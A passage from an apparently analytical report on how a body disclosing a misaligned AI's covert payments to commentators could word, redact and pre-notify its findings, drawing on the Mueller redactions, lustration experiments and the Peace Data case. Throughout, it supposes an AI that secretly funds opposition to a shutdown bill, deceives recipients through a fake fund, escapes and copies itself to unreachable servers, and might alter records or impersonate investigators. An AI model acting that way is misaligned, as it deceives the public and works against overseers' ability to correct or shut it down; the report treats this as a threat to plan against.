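An AI case would share some of these weaknesses. A court can't try an AI, so there might never be a verdict unless the AI had human accomplices. A new government, or new managers at the company that published the finding, might also have reasons to disown it. The disclosing body should therefore act early, when recipients are most likely to cooperate. It could ask the commentator to publish their own emails with the fund, which would remain public even if the commentator later changed their story.

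People paid by an AI might find it harder to present themselves as victims, though. Pool could insult Putin and carry on with his show. But the commentator opposes the shutdown bill, and "an AI deceived me" is a fairly good argument for passing it.

### Confession, exposure and dismissal

Pool's first statement conditionally accepted the facts and admitted no fault. Experiments in central Europe suggest that the public values an admission of fault.

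Under their lustration systems, the Czech Republic dismissed officials who had informed for the communist secret police, Hungary exposed their past, and Poland offered them a second chance if they confessed. Comparing the countries directly would reveal little because they differ in so many other ways, so *Lustration and Transitional Justice* (David, 2011) tested all three methods in each country.

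In May and June 2007, interviewers read about 1,000 people in each country a story about a Mr Novak (Nowak in Poland, Kovács in Hungary), an expert in an enterprise who had secretly reported on his colleagues and had recently got a job in a government ministry. David randomly assigned 16 versions of the story. They varied in whether Novak confessed or denied his past, whether details of his informing, including his cover name, were published, and whether the ministry dismissed or kept him. The order of the confession and the publication also varied.

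People then rated the ministry on four points: whether they trusted it, and whether they thought it would be efficient, obey the law and be loyal to democracy. David added the answers into a score from 0 to 16. These are the averages for the three countries together:

| Method | Average trust with it | Average trust without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dismissal (otherwise he kept his job) | 8.60 | 5.73 | 2.87 |
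| Confession (otherwise he denied it) | 7.63 | 6.68 | 0.95 |
| Exposure (otherwise nothing was published) | 7.30 | 7.01 | 0.29 |

Dismissal had by far the largest effect, and that effect was clear in every country. Confession had about a third of the effect of dismissal. It clearly helped in the Czech Republic and Hungary, but in Poland the difference was too small to rule out chance. The effect of exposure could not be distinguished from chance, either overall or in any one country.

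*Lustration systems and trust* (2012), by Susanne Choi and Roman David, also reports that dismissal and confession increased trust in Novak himself, while exposure reduced it. Publishing the shameful details therefore hurt him without detectably helping the institution, and his own admission helped both.

This seems to support letting recipients tell their own story, and David found some evidence for that in Poland, where a confession worked better if the exposure had not come first. But confession in these experiments meant admitting to a wrong, and David thinks people give wrongdoers a second chance when they show a change of heart. A commentator who says "I was the victim of an AI" shows no such change, and an innocent one has little to repent of. The nearest equivalent would be "It deceived me, and I should have insisted on meeting the founder". A report that describes the commentator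 purely as a victim gives them no reason to admit that they should have checked.

The experiments also differ from the naming decision in other ways. Novak knew that he was informing on people, whereas the recipients did not know that a misaligned AI was paying them. Everyone who heard the story already knew what Novak had done, so "exposure" only added embarrassing details such as his cover name. The experiments therefore did not compare naming somebody with leaving them anonymous. They also measured trust in a ministry that had employed Novak, while a disclosing body wants people to believe a finding about somebody it has never employed. Dismissal has no obvious counterpart either, since a commentator who owns the show has no employer to dismiss them.

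People who thought that Novak had informed out of self-interest trusted the ministry less than people who thought he had acted from ideology. This is relevant to extravagant pay because it fits the suspicion that an audience will be less forgiving of a recipient who seems to have acted for the money. But David did not assign these motives at random, so other differences between the respondents may explain the result.

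Revelations in the region affected trust less than reformers had predicted. Justice in Conflict's *Lustration of Informers to Promote Trust* (2024) points out that many collaborators stayed in positions of public trust and that voters kept electing some of them. It adds that, in practice, collaborators did not necessarily lack integrity.

### Three ways to word one finding

Suppose the disclosing body has traced the commentator's $360,000 to the AI. The body could write that the commentator "collaborated with" the AI, "was paid by" it or "was deceived by" it. These are different claims, and each requires different evidence.

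"Collaborated with" implies that the commentator knew who they were dealing with and worked towards a shared purpose. The contract and the videos can't establish this, since they could look the same if the commentator had believed the fund was real. The body would need evidence that the commentator knew, like the Tenet founders' alleged messages about "the Russians", and evidence that the commentator then helped the AI.

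Stating that a commentator "was paid by" an AI requires evidence that the AI controlled a media fund and that the fund paid the commentator, but not evidence of what the commentator knew. Because people normally know who pays them, many readers will take the phrase to mean that the commentator knowingly worked for an AI. "Received money that the AI sent through a fake media fund" is much less likely to mislead, though it also requires proof that the fund was a front. It is probably the best wording when investigators have not established what the recipient knew.

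"Was deceived by" needs more evidence than "was paid by", even if it sounds kinder. Somebody must have told the commentator something false, and the commentator must have believed it. In the Tenet case, prosecutors could point to the CV that Founder-1 sent to Commentator-1, who agreed to work with the company after receiving it. They described nothing comparable for Commentator-4. Founder-1 introduced an RT employee to Commentator-4 as the head of the editing team without mentioning RT, but that deception was about an editor and shows little about what Commentator-4 believed about the money. A body that writes "deceived" should therefore say what the deception was about.

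The description should also say who deceived the recipients. If the AI hired a man to play the founder on video calls, and he knew that the fund was fake, then he deceived the commentator on the AI's behalf. Leaving him out would be unfair to readers and would help him avoid blame.

Like "unwitting", "victim" should not be applied to every recipient as a courtesy. If the body calls 40 people deceived and a reporter then finds a message in which one of them joked about the fake founder, readers will doubt the description of the other 39.

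If the evidence supports calling recipients "deceived", the body gains little by also calling them "victims". "Deceived" describes what happened, while "victim" also suggests that the person suffered and was not at fault, which readers may reasonably dispute about somebody who earned $100,000 per video. Recipients can call themselves victims if they want to, as Tenet's best-known commentators did within hours.

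An entry for the commentator might read: "A media fund the AI controlled paid the host $360,000 over twelve months. The fund claimed a private investor was behind it, and the host's messages from the time show that the host believed this. The host asked once to meet the investor, and did not ask again after the fund refused." The host could read this out on the show without confessing to anything. Viewers would also learn the amount and the refused request, so they could decide whether the host should have asked again.

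## Removing names from the published report

If the disclosing body decides to keep the commentator anonymous, it has to remove the name and any other identifying details. The US Justice Department tried to do this with the 2019 Mueller report, which describes Americans whom Russian operatives had used without their knowledge. The department then spent more than two years defending its redactions in court, where it had to explain its reasons in unusual detail.

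### The Mueller redactions

Robert Mueller, the special counsel who investigated Russian interference in the 2016 US election, gave his report to Attorney General William Barr in March 2019. Barr published it on 18 April with four kinds of material blacked out: grand jury proceedings, which federal rules keep secret; details that would have exposed investigative techniques; information that would have harmed continuing cases; and information that would have damaged the privacy and reputations of people Barr called "peripheral third parties". Each redaction had a short label giving the reason. In court, the Department of Justice (2019) cited press estimates that the redactions covered 8% of the 448 pages.

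The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, and the news outlet BuzzFeed sued for the full text under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA). This law lets anyone request federal records, but agencies may withhold some of them, including law enforcement records whose release could unjustifiably invade somebody's privacy. To defend the redactions, the department added codes in the margins that gave more precise reasons. Brinkmann (2019), in *Declaration of Vanessa R. Brinkmann*, explained the codes to the court as a senior lawyer in the office that handles such requests. Four of them concerned privacy:

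| Whom the code covered | What the department removed |
|---|---|
| Unwitting third parties | Names, social media accounts and other contact information |
| People Mueller investigated but did not charge | Names and identifying details, including circumstances that would reveal who they were |
| A subject of the investigation, Roger Stone, who was awaiting trial, and others connected with his case | Unpublished information about them and the case |
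| People the report merely mentions | Names, accounts, contact information and other identifying details |

Brinkmann wrote that Russia had "essentially victimized" the unwitting people, because they apparently did not know they were dealing with Russians. Any new fact about the investigation set off press scrutiny and partisan attacks, so publishing their names would expose them to harassment and possibly worse. She weighed this against the public interest, which under FOIA meant only whether the names would help people understand how the department did its job, and concluded that they would not help at all. The department's lawyers cited an older ruling that even a modest privacy interest always prevails when there is no public interest to weigh against it.

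In a few places the department also removed the names of Facebook groups. Readers could otherwise have looked up a group and found the people who posted in it.

But the Department of Justice left a good deal of detail in the coded copy of the report that it published. Readers can still learn that the operatives paid a Florida woman more than $1,000 to attend rallies in Florida and New York dressed as Hillary Clinton in a prison jumpsuit. The operatives also paid an activist a similar amount in connection with several Black social justice rallies in late 2016, and hired a self-defence instructor in New York through an invented group called Black Fist. In one footnote, the department hid the first half of an email address but left the Trump campaign's domain, so readers can tell where that person worked.

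Anybody who attended the rally would remember the woman in the jumpsuit, and a man who had built a cage for the operatives had already told CNN about it. The redactions made these people harder for strangers to find but did little to hide them from anyone who knew the events.

The department also left in the names of some prominent people whom the operation had apparently fooled. It named the television host Sean Hannity and the former ambassador Michael McFaul as having retweeted or answered accounts that the Russians ran. Their tweets were already public, which is probably why the department treated them differently from people who had exchanged private messages.

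### What the courts decided

In March 2020 Judge Reggie Walton, who heard the case, ruled that the court could not accept the redactions without checking them, because of how Barr had acted and what he had said about the report. Walton ordered the department to give him the full text, and after reading it he sent back a spreadsheet of questions. The department answered under seal and then at a hearing that the plaintiffs could not attend.

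Walton ruled that September in *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. United States Department of Justice* (2020), in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia. By then the department had released the material on Stone, whose trial was over. Walton upheld all the remaining privacy redactions. He accepted that harassment was likely, and found that the plaintiffs had not shown how names would help the public understand what the government had done. He upheld the redactions even for names that people could guess, because under earlier rulings an agency may not reveal a name in law enforcement records even to a requester who already knows it.

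Walton rejected the department's separate argument that some passages about uncharged people were confidential internal deliberation. He found that they explained decisions Mueller had already made, according to the Department of Justice's summary, *Elec. Priv. Info. Ctr. v. DOJ* (2020). The department could still withhold those passages where the privacy exemption also applied.

BuzzFeed appealed, but only over people whom Mueller had investigated but not charged. The three appeals judges also read the full text, and Henderson (2021) explained their decision in *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. United States Department of Justice*. They ordered the release of several passages on why Mueller had not charged anyone over suspected campaign violations. The facts in those passages already appeared elsewhere in the report, so releasing them would reveal Mueller's legal reasoning without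 further harming anyone's reputation. The judges withheld passages about people he had investigated for false statements, because those contained new and highly stigmatising facts.

A redactor can apply the same test by asking what each passage adds to the facts already published. Suppose the report on the AI has already said that Commentator A asked to meet the fund's founder and dropped the matter after a refusal. A paragraph explaining why investigators did not consider A wilfully blind adds reasoning but no new facts about A, so it can stay. An email in which A discusses a divorce with the fund's grants officer is new and private, and would hurt A if readers have guessed who A is. The redactor should remove it unless a finding depends on it.

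### Limits of the precedent

EPIC conceded that the balance favoured keeping the unwitting people's names secret, and Walton approved those redactions with little opposition. BuzzFeed did not include them in its appeal, and the appeals court never considered them.

Most of these people had also taken no money. They had shared a post, answered a message or, if they were reporters, received stolen emails. The few payments the report describes were small. The self-defence instructor is fairly similar to a painter whom an AI hires for a day, but a judge might feel differently about a commentator who received $360,000.

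FOIA counts only the public's interest in the government's conduct, which limits the precedent more than either of these. The name of someone Russia fooled reveals almost nothing about the Justice Department, so even a small loss of privacy was enough to justify withholding it. Viewers may want to know who paid the host they trust, and voters may want to know who funded a candidate, but these interests didn't count. The case is therefore good evidence that a US agency can lawfully withhold such names, but hardly evidence that the public is better off without them.

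The result could change if the names were relevant to the government's conduct. Henderson accepted that the public has a strong interest in whether officials had the evidence but "pulled [their] punches". If investigators had been lenient with a recipient who was a minister's adviser, knowing that person's identity would help to show it.

FOIA also covers only US federal agencies. An AI developer or online platform that published its own findings would not have to justify its redactions to a judge under this law, and could not cite the Mueller rulings as proof that it had redacted fairly.

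### The rule on people nobody has charged

A rule in the Justice Department's staff manual is closer to what a disclosing body needs. The department expanded it in February 2024, and emptywheel's *In Advance of Robert Hur Hit Job, DOJ Updated Public Identification Policy* (2024) quotes the new text. After a case closes, staff should not identify an uncharged person, by name or by an "unnecessarily specific description", unless a senior official approves.

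That official may consider the person's privacy, safety and reputation, the effect on other investigations, and any need to protect public safety. Unlike a court applying FOIA, the official may also ask whether the public has "a significant need to know the information". The government's reasons must "substantially outweigh" the harm to the person, and staff may reveal only as much as those reasons require. Staff do not need prior approval when court proceedings give them a strong reason to name somebody, such as in a conspiracy trial where a string of vague descriptions could confuse the jury.

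The rule leaves names out by default because someone who is never charged gets no trial at which to answer the accusation. In *Guilty Without Charge*, Robbins (2004) made a similar complaint about unindicted co-conspirators, people whom a grand jury names as participants in a crime without charging them. Robbins argued that they lose their reputations and job opportunities, and have little practical chance of running for office, although they are not parties to the trial.

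The phrase "unnecessarily specific description" is the most useful part of the rule for a redactor. Seven months after the department adopted this version, prosecutors quoted the words that let readers identify Tenet Media, although a paraphrase would have told them almost as much about the alleged scheme.

A body also needs a separate rule for what it writes about people everyone can already identify. Within days of the 2024 change, a Justice Department official cited the new wording to defend unflattering remarks that another special counsel, Robert Hur, had made about President Joe Biden, whom he had not charged. Biden's lawyers replied that the rule covers whether to identify somebody, not what to say about them. Emptywheel, a blog on national security law, agreed with the lawyers. Likewise, a rule that lets the report name the commentator would not also let it call them foolish.

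### How readers work out the missing names

Re-identification usually works by combining details that wouldn't identify anyone on their own. Suppose 3,000 people in a country have political video shows, 150 of them regularly discuss AI, 40 of those oppose the shutdown bill, and five of the 40 doubled their coverage of it in March. If the report includes these details about Commentator A and adds that they used to present sports programmes, only one person may fit.

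How many details a reader needs to identify someone depends on what the reader already knows. A stranger may have only a search engine, but a commentator's former producer knows which month the fund's money arrived, and the commentator's accountant knows the exact sum. The body publishing the report can make identification hard for strangers, but it can rarely prevent the producer from recognising the show, and the producer can then tell everyone else. The AI could also leak its own list of the people it paid.

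Even explaining redactions can give readers clues. After the Justice Department added codes for its redactions to the Mueller report, emptywheel's *How to Read the Mueller Report Referrals* (2019) used them to guess at names in a list of matters that Mueller had referred to other prosecutors. The list was alphabetical and a few names were visible, which narrowed the possibilities for the rest. The codes also showed which hidden entries were connected with Stone's case. From these clues the blogger suspected that the last entry was WikiLeaks, which had published the stolen emails. These were only guesses, but the department could have made guessing harder by putting the list in random order.

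People may trust a redaction more when they know the reason for it, but the reason can also help identify the person. If only two of the AI's 40 recipients held public office, labeling Commentator A's entry "elected official" would narrow the candidates to two. The body could instead explain its reasons once for the whole report and give the number of redactions of each kind.

### A procedure for payment records

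Payment records are especially risky to publish because other people hold copies of much of the same information. Before publishing, the body should list every detail it plans to print about each recipient and consider where else that detail appears.

| Detail | How it could identify the commentator | What to publish instead |
|---|---|---|
| Name | It also turns up in file names, company names and the title of the show | A pseudonym, with the list in random order |
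| Account handle | Anyone can search for a username or email address | The type of account, with no part of the address |
| Exact sum | $361,250 may match an invoice or a company's accounts | A range, such as $250,000 to $500,000 |
| Date | Readers can compare it with the dates of videos | A quarter of the year, or only the order of events |
| Contract phrase | The commentator may have used the same words on air or on a website | A paraphrase |
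| Cryptocurrency address | A public ledger may show every payment to and from it | No address for the recipient or the front |

Readers can also combine these details to work out what the report withholds. If the body publishes the total for all 40 recipients and exact sums for 39 of them, readers can find the last sum by subtraction. If only one person received more than $250,000, that range identifies the payment as surely as the exact figure would. A common safeguard, k-anonymity, requires every published combination of details to fit at least *k* people. If *k* is five, the body would widen the ranges until at least four other recipients shared Commentator A's published amount, period and occupation.

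This protects A from somebody who already knows that A is on the list and wants to find A's entry. But if all five people who match the description were semi-witting, that person learns that A was too, without knowing which entry is A's. The body should therefore check what the people in each group have in common before it publishes anything about what they knew.

Cryptocurrency payments need more care than bank transfers because Bitcoin and many other cryptocurrencies record the sender's address, the recipient's address, the amount and the time of every transfer on a public ledger. If the report prints the front's address, readers can list every address it paid directly. A commentator who once posted their own address to collect donations would be easy to find. Even if the report omits both addresses, readers may be able to find them from the exact amount and day, because only one transfer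 on the ledger may match.

Hiding the front's address prevents outsiders from checking its payments on the ledger, one of the few records they could check without trusting the investigators. If the report names the recipients, the investigators can publish the address too. Otherwise, they could let an independent reviewer follow the payments and confirm the totals.

Every detail the body blurs makes some finding harder to check. If the body reports that the commentator's coverage of the bill doubled once the payments began, readers need to know the order of events but not the exact dates. If the size of the payments matters more, the body could give a fairly narrow range and leave out the occupation. It should never invent details to mislead readers, because if one were discovered, everybody would have good reason to doubt the rest.

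Before publication, people who did not work on the investigation should try to identify every pseudonym, using search engines and AI models as hostile readers would. If they identify anyone, the body has to remove more detail or accept that it is in effect naming that person. Somebody should also check the files for leftover names. Text under a black box in a PDF may still be copyable, and a name removed from the main report may remain in an appendix.

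A written policy protects people only if officials follow it. During the US government's release of its files on Jeffrey Epstein, the financier and sex offender, in 2025 and 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that the FBI was pushing to publish them with some details about victims and witnesses left in. Kristina Rose, a former director of the Justice Department's Office for Victims of Crime, responded in Justice Connection's *DOJ's Possible Exposure of Victim and Witness Identities* that revealing identifying details without the victims' permission or consultation was a betrayal of trust and a violation of the department's own policies. Her statement concerned a possible exposure, so it does not establish whose details became public.

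Rose's point about consultation applies to any redaction. An official may think "a former sports presenter" reveals nothing, but the commentator would know at once that colleagues will recognise the description.

### Independent review of the full text

Nyhan and colleagues found in experiments that blacked-out text can make official documents less convincing. Readers can't tell whether it hides an innocent person's name or an official's mistake. The body could let an independent reviewer read the full text and report whether the redactions are justified.

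In the Mueller case, judges reviewed the redactions. After Judge Walton ordered the Justice Department to hand over the full report, the department released a substantial amount of material that it had previously withheld. The appeals judges then found a few more passages that it could safely release, but they and Walton left most of the disputed privacy redactions in place. An outsider can therefore catch excessive secrecy without exposing everyone. The review may not have made the public trust the report more, because a reader who suspects the government may also suspect its judges.

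The review also came late. Walton ruled 17 months after Barr published the report, and the appeals court took another 14 months. By then most people who cared about the investigation had presumably made up their minds. A body publishing findings about an AI could bring in a reviewer before publication, though this would cause some delay.

The judges checked whether the department had lawful grounds for hiding each passage, not whether Mueller's findings were true. A sceptic of the AI finding would first ask whether Commentator A exists and took the money. To answer that, a reviewer would need the unredacted report, the bank records and the AI's transcripts, and should be able to speak to recipients who agree.

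The reviewer should also check that the body treated its friends and its critics alike. This matters most if the AI's developer publishes the findings, because the recipients might include its customers or people who had lobbied for it. If the developer leaves out those recipients' names but names commentators who attacked it, each decision might look defensible on its own, and only someone who can see all 40 names would notice the pattern.

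A court or legislature could appoint the reviewer, since one chosen and paid by the developer would reassure few people. If the recipients come from opposing camps, each camp could nominate a reviewer, and a joint statement from the two would be harder to dismiss as partisan. The statement could give the number of redactions they examined, how many they asked the body to reverse and how many it did reverse. It should also include any disagreement between them.

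The body could also deposit the full report with a court or archive and publish the file's hash, a short string of characters calculated from the file. Changing even one letter of the file produces a different hash, so if the names are released years later, anyone can confirm that the body did not alter the text. Before calculating the hash, the body would have to add a long random string to the file and keep that string secret until the release. Otherwise a reader could fill the gaps with likely names and calculate the hash of each version until one matched.

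## Telling recipients before publication

The commentator will recognise themselves in the report even if it calls them Commentator A. They can find out on the day it appears, probably from a reporter, or the disclosing body can tell them beforehand in a private notice.

### What to put in the notice

The notice should include the evidence about the recipient, the exact wording the body plans to publish about them, a deadline for their reply, and an offer to let them speak before the report appears.

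The commentator's records show only a media fund, so they have little reason to believe a letter that merely asserts an AI was behind it. The most useful evidence is something the commentator can check. If the AI's transcripts contain four drafts of an email that the fund sent in March, the commentator can compare the last draft with the message in their inbox. The commentator could reply that investigators copied the email and invented the drafts, so the body should let an expert of the commentator's choice inspect the transcripts. Matching drafts also can't establish that no human was instructing the AI, so the notice should explain how investigators ruled that out. Someone who faces a damaging claim deserves to see this evidence, and it may persuade them if they sincerely doubt the finding.

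Seeing the wording lets the commentator correct mistakes, such as a payment that never arrived. The Canadian committee that attributed two episodes to one MP, when the second concerned somebody else, might have caught the error if that MP had read the sentence. It also makes the commentator less likely to imagine something worse, since someone who hears only that they are "in the report" may prepare to fight a charge of collaboration when the draft says that the AI deceived them. The commentator should see only their own entry, because the full report would do more damage if it leaked.

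Recipients need a deadline for replying, because without one they could hold up publication by never answering. It has to leave them time to search a year of emails and talk to a lawyer, which probably takes a week or two. If they get only a few hours, a lawyer is likely to issue a blanket denial, which the recipient may then feel bound to repeat. If a recipient doesn't reply, the report should include that fact without presenting it as an admission.

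The commentator could then tell viewers the story, perhaps the evening before publication. They owe viewers a correction anyway, and in David's Polish experiment a confession worked better when it came before exposure. Someone who has just announced that an AI fooled them will also find it awkward to call the finding false the next day. But a recipient who intends to deny everything gets the same time to prepare, and the body should not push anyone it has promised to keep anonymous into speaking. The notice also should not demand repayment, as FTX's confidential letters to politicians did, because a recipient who expects to have to return the money has a reason to dispute everything.

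### US and British practice

The US Justice Department has had a policy on alerting people in roughly this position since 19 July 2018, when The Washington Times (2018) reported its announcement. At the end of August 2026, it was still in the *National Security* chapter of the department's staff manual, as section 9-90.730, in a version dated November 2022. Under the policy, officials may disclose what they know about a foreign influence operation to "alert unwitting recipients of foreign government-sponsored covert support", as far as this helps to counter the threat. Alerting the public is a separate purpose with its own test, so the department can tell only the recipient. According to Lawfare, the department may decide not to go public if that would amplify the operation's message or hurt the victim again.

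The policy doesn't require officials to alert anyone, and it gives recipients no right to see the evidence or reply to it. It also excludes support from unknown or domestic sources that aren't acting for a foreign government, so it would not cover an AI that had escaped from an American company and was working for itself. Officials may seldom use the policy even in the cases it covers, because the government that took office in 2025 closed the FBI's task force on foreign influence. A body disclosing an AI's payments could still borrow two of the policy's principles: party politics must play no part in deciding whom to alert, and the department publicly blames a foreign government only when it has high confidence.

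British public inquiries have a firmer duty. Under the Inquiry Rules 2006, a statutory inquiry may not publish significant criticism of a person until it has sent them a warning letter and given them a reasonable opportunity to respond. The letter must state the proposed criticism and the facts behind it, and refer to the supporting evidence. The person must keep the letter confidential. Lawyers call the practice Maxwellisation, after the publisher Robert Maxwell, who went to court in the 1970s over a government report that judged him unfit to run a public company.

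This can be slow. The Iraq Inquiry, which followed a similar procedure, finished its public hearings in 2011 but didn't report until 2016, and critics blamed part of the delay on the exchange of letters. The British rule also protects only people whom an inquiry criticises. A commentator whom the AI deceived might get no letter, even though the report could end their career, so a body disclosing an AI's payments should write to every recipient it describes. An AI developer has no legal power to make recipients keep the letter secret. Asking them to sign a confidentiality agreement would look like buying their silence, so the developer could only request that they keep it private.

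### Briefings for Canadian politicians

Hogue found problems with more than one of the ways Canadian agencies have warned politicians about foreign interference. In June 2021 the intelligence service CSIS gave the MP Michael Chong a general briefing on foreign interference. It did not tell him that a Chinese diplomat was researching him and his family for possible sanctions, because that was classified. Nearly two years later he read in the Globe and Mail that China had targeted him. CSIS then explained that in its reports "target" can mean a person of interest rather than someone in danger. Hogue accepted that there may never have been a physical threat, but thought CSIS should have found a way to tell him as much as possible. A letter advising the commentator to "be careful about sponsors" would be too general to be of much use, as Chong's first briefing was.

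After the newspaper story, the government ordered CSIS to inform parliamentarians of threats to them, and CSIS took this to include unverified information. On 26 May 2023 it briefed the MP Erin O'Toole. Officials had carefully written the script to separate what they were sure of from what they weren't, but the briefing was long and oral, and O'Toole could not take notes. Four days later he described it in the House of Commons. CSIS concluded that he had disclosed classified information and presented some unverified claims without the proper qualifications. O'Toole denied overstating anything. Anyone might struggle to remember which of many claims came with a caveat, and a written notice that marks each one as confirmed or unconfirmed would avoid the problem.

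CSIS paused its briefings until September while officials set up a system of committees to check the wording. Hogue noted that the new procedure sets no time limits for its steps and thought it should.

The worst failure concerned APT 31, a hacking group that works for China's Ministry of State Security. In January 2021 it sent emails with tracking links to members of an international alliance of parliamentarians who are wary of China. Canada's cyber security centre alerted the IT staff of the House of Commons, who could identify the MPs from the technical data. The staff asked eight MPs whether they had received the emails, then found that the House's system had quarantined the messages. Nobody told the MPs that Chinese hackers had targeted them. They found out in the spring of 2024, after US prosecutors had mentioned the campaign in an indictment and the FBI had briefed the alliance's staff.

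Two of the MPs, John McKay and Garnett Genuis, agreed that somebody should have told them, but McKay thought it was the House's job and Genuis thought it was the government's. The former director of CSIS said that the cyber centre had been the lead agency. The head of the centre's parent agency said that only the House could identify the MPs, and the House's IT staff said that the centre had never advised them to inform anyone. The IT staff also objected, reasonably, that they see hundreds of millions of attempted attacks a year and can't brief MPs on each one that fails. Hogue found that it had been unclear who was responsible.

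Information about an AI's payments would be just as scattered. The developer has the transcripts and the bank knows whose account received the money. The police may have both but assume that the developer is telling the recipients. Before anybody publishes, they should agree on who will write to the recipient, preferably someone with no stake in the recipient's politics. Justin Trudeau, then prime minister, told Hogue's inquiry that it was awkward for him, as the leader of one party, to deal with intelligence about another party's members. It would be similarly awkward for a regulator that would gain powers under the shutdown bill to tell the bill's best-known opponent that an AI had been paying for the show.

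If the recipient is an election candidate, the body should tell them no later than it tells their party leader. Hogue warned that a leader who acts on secret intelligence may have to drop someone without explaining why or hearing their side.

A later warning to Chong went better. In August 2023 officials briefed him on a campaign of false stories about him on the Chinese app WeChat, and also made the information public. Chong said this gave him some protection and reassurance, though he would have liked it sooner.

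### The Peace Data writers

The closest precedent for telling people who didn't know who was paying them is Peace Data, a fake left-wing news site. Its invented editors approached freelance writers, mostly online, and offered up to $250 an article. On 1 September 2020, after a tip from the FBI, Facebook and Twitter announced that the site belonged to a Russian operation. Facebook linked it to the organisation that had advertised the 2016 rallies in Florida, while Twitter attributed it only to Russian state actors.

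Facebook's *August 2020 Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior Report* (2020) described the writers as unwitting and named none of them. The company said it was notifying people it believed the network had contacted. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Facebook takes down Russian operation that recruited U.S. journalists* (2020) put their number at about 200, which probably includes people who never wrote for the site. But Facebook made the announcement before it had sent many of the notices, and reporters reached some people before Facebook did.

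Jack Delaney, a 26-year-old in Brooklyn who had lost his restaurant job, got a Twitter message from a reporter and then a short phone call, he writes in CounterPunch's *It's Time To Nationalize Social Media And Big Tech* (2020). Laura Walters, a New Zealander in London, told TVNZ that she started "furiously googling" after hearing from a news agency. Colin Munro Wood, who had written for the site without pay, learned from a reporter's email. The NZ Herald reported that neither Facebook nor the FBI had contacted him by the next day, and that he was confused that they didn't want to talk to him. Another writer, Krakow, had just sent in his tenth article, according to Slate's *Peace Data, an apparent Russian disinformation outlet, tried to recruit me*. He had presumably kept writing for the operation while investigators were looking into it.

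None of these writers is on record as denying Russia's role. Delaney told CNN that he was angrier with himself than with Putin (*How an American who lost his job due to Covid-19 got roped*, 2020). He published at least two accounts, one in the Guardian and one in CounterPunch, which had earlier ignored the fake editors when they tried to place his articles there. In the CounterPunch account he argued for nationalising social media, so he accepted the finding and drew his own political lesson from it. The commentator might similarly announce that an AI had fooled them and that they still oppose the shutdown bill.

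Walters said she felt "pretty stupid" and was speaking publicly to warn others, according to On the Media's *How Real Journalism Gets Turned into Propaganda*. She and a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, wrote a guide to the signs she had missed, such as computer-generated portraits and nearly empty social media profiles. The guide, *How Journalists Become an Unwitting Cog in the Influence Machine* (Wanless and Walters, 2020), reports that more than twenty journalists learned the truth on 1 September. Facebook had left their names out, so they could choose whether to be identified. Some were happy for the press to name them, and others wanted anonymity to protect their careers.

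This case counts against the argument that private notice prevents denial. Reporters surprised these writers, much as a television crew had surprised the Florida woman, and the writers believed what they heard. But they had earned at most a few hundred dollars each from most of these arrangements, and Facebook had called them unwitting from the start. The commentator has $360,000 and a large audience at stake. Writers who rejected the finding may also have avoided reporters. For now, fairness and accuracy are stronger reasons to give notice than any evidence that it reduces denials.

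The front quickly denied the finding. As the news broke, and before Wood had heard anything from the investigators, one of the fake editors emailed him to complain of "a coordinated attack on our website" and promise the site's writers a full statement. Dhaka Tribune's *Duped by Russia, freelancers ensnared in disinformation campaign* (2020) reports that another told Reuters the editors were confused by the accusations, but refused to speak by phone or video. Wood had already found his editors strange and was not persuaded, but a writer who liked and trusted them might have been.

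### What can go wrong

The most likely problem is a leak. If the body notifies 40 recipients and each has a 5% chance of talking to somebody who tells the press, the chance of at least one leak is about 87%. Officials leak too, as the story about Chong shows. The body should have a short public statement ready before it sends the first notice. If the news gets out, the body can then publish the main finding within hours and hold back the individual entries until it has the recipients' replies.

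Recipients could also destroy evidence. A recipient who joked with a producer about the fund's invented founder has good reason to delete the messages. Before notifying recipients, investigators should get copies of records from the bank, the email provider and any hiring marketplace. But some conversations may exist only on recipients' phones. The Daily Beast's *Leaked Documents Show Russian Trolls Tried to Infiltrate Left-Wing Media* (2020) drew on chat logs and emails between Peace Data's editors and contributors, after the platforms removed the site's accounts. So the notice should ask recipients to keep all their records, and the body should copy the front's accounts before anyone shuts them down.

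Showing recipients the evidence before publication is fair to them, but a recipient who sees all of it can adjust their story to fit. Investigators can avoid this by first interviewing the commentator, before handing over the notice, about who they thought was paying and whether they ever doubted it. The commentator should know before answering that the interview is about the fund, and should be free to bring a lawyer.

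Two weeks' warning also gives the commentator time to prepare a counter-story and line up allies. The body can limit this by keeping the period short but can't prevent it, and Peace Data's operators needed no warning to issue their denial. An objection made privately is more useful than one made on publication day, because investigators can check it before publishing. A correct objection saves them from a serious mistake, and they can print an incorrect one with the bank record that contradicts it.

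If the AI is still running, telling recipients creates problems that the Canadian agencies did not have. The commentator would naturally write to the fund to ask whether the notice is true, which would tell the AI that investigators have found it. The AI might then send its own explanation, as Peace Data's editor did, alter records or pay for a denial. If the commentator gave the fund access to a shared calendar or folder, the AI might read the notice without anyone forwarding it. It could also impersonate the investigators and ask recipients to delete their files.

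For these reasons an official should deliver the notice in person, and the commentator should be able to confirm who the official is by calling a published number. The official should ask the commentator not to contact the fund. If another $30,000 arrives in the meantime, the commentator should set it aside, since returning it would also alert the AI.

### Order and timing

A body with some control over the AI could work to roughly this timetable:

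| When | What the body does | Which risk this limits |
|---|---|---|
| Before any notice | Copies records held by banks, email providers and the front's hosts | Destroyed or altered evidence |
| Before any notice | Has the developer isolate the AI and cut off its access to the front's accounts | Warning the AI |
| Before any notice | Agrees on one sender and drafts a short public statement | Confusion over who should tell recipients, and leaks |
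| 14 days before publication | Interviews each recipient, then hands over the written notice, reaching all of them within a day or two | Adjusted stories, and recipients learning from one another |
| 14 to 4 days before | Receives replies and checks them against the records | Factual errors |
| 3 days before | Sends each recipient the final wording of their own entry | Surprise on publication day |
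| The evening before | Lets recipients speak publicly if they wish | Recipients having to react to someone else's account |
| Publication day | Publishes the report with recipients' replies | An unanswered counter-story |

If the AI has copied itself to servers that nobody can reach, two weeks is too long to wait. The body might then give recipients 48 hours, which is enough to catch a wrong name or amount but not to search a year of emails. After that, it should publish the finding about the AI, because other people may still be taking its money, but withhold judgement about what individual recipients knew until they have had a proper chance to answer.

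Elections also complicate the timing. If the body notifies a candidate two weeks before polling day, the news could leak when it would do the most harm, but waiting until afterwards means people vote without knowing who funded the campaign. The body can reduce the pressure by setting its rule on election timing before it knows which party the recipients belong to.

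## Choosing which recipients to name

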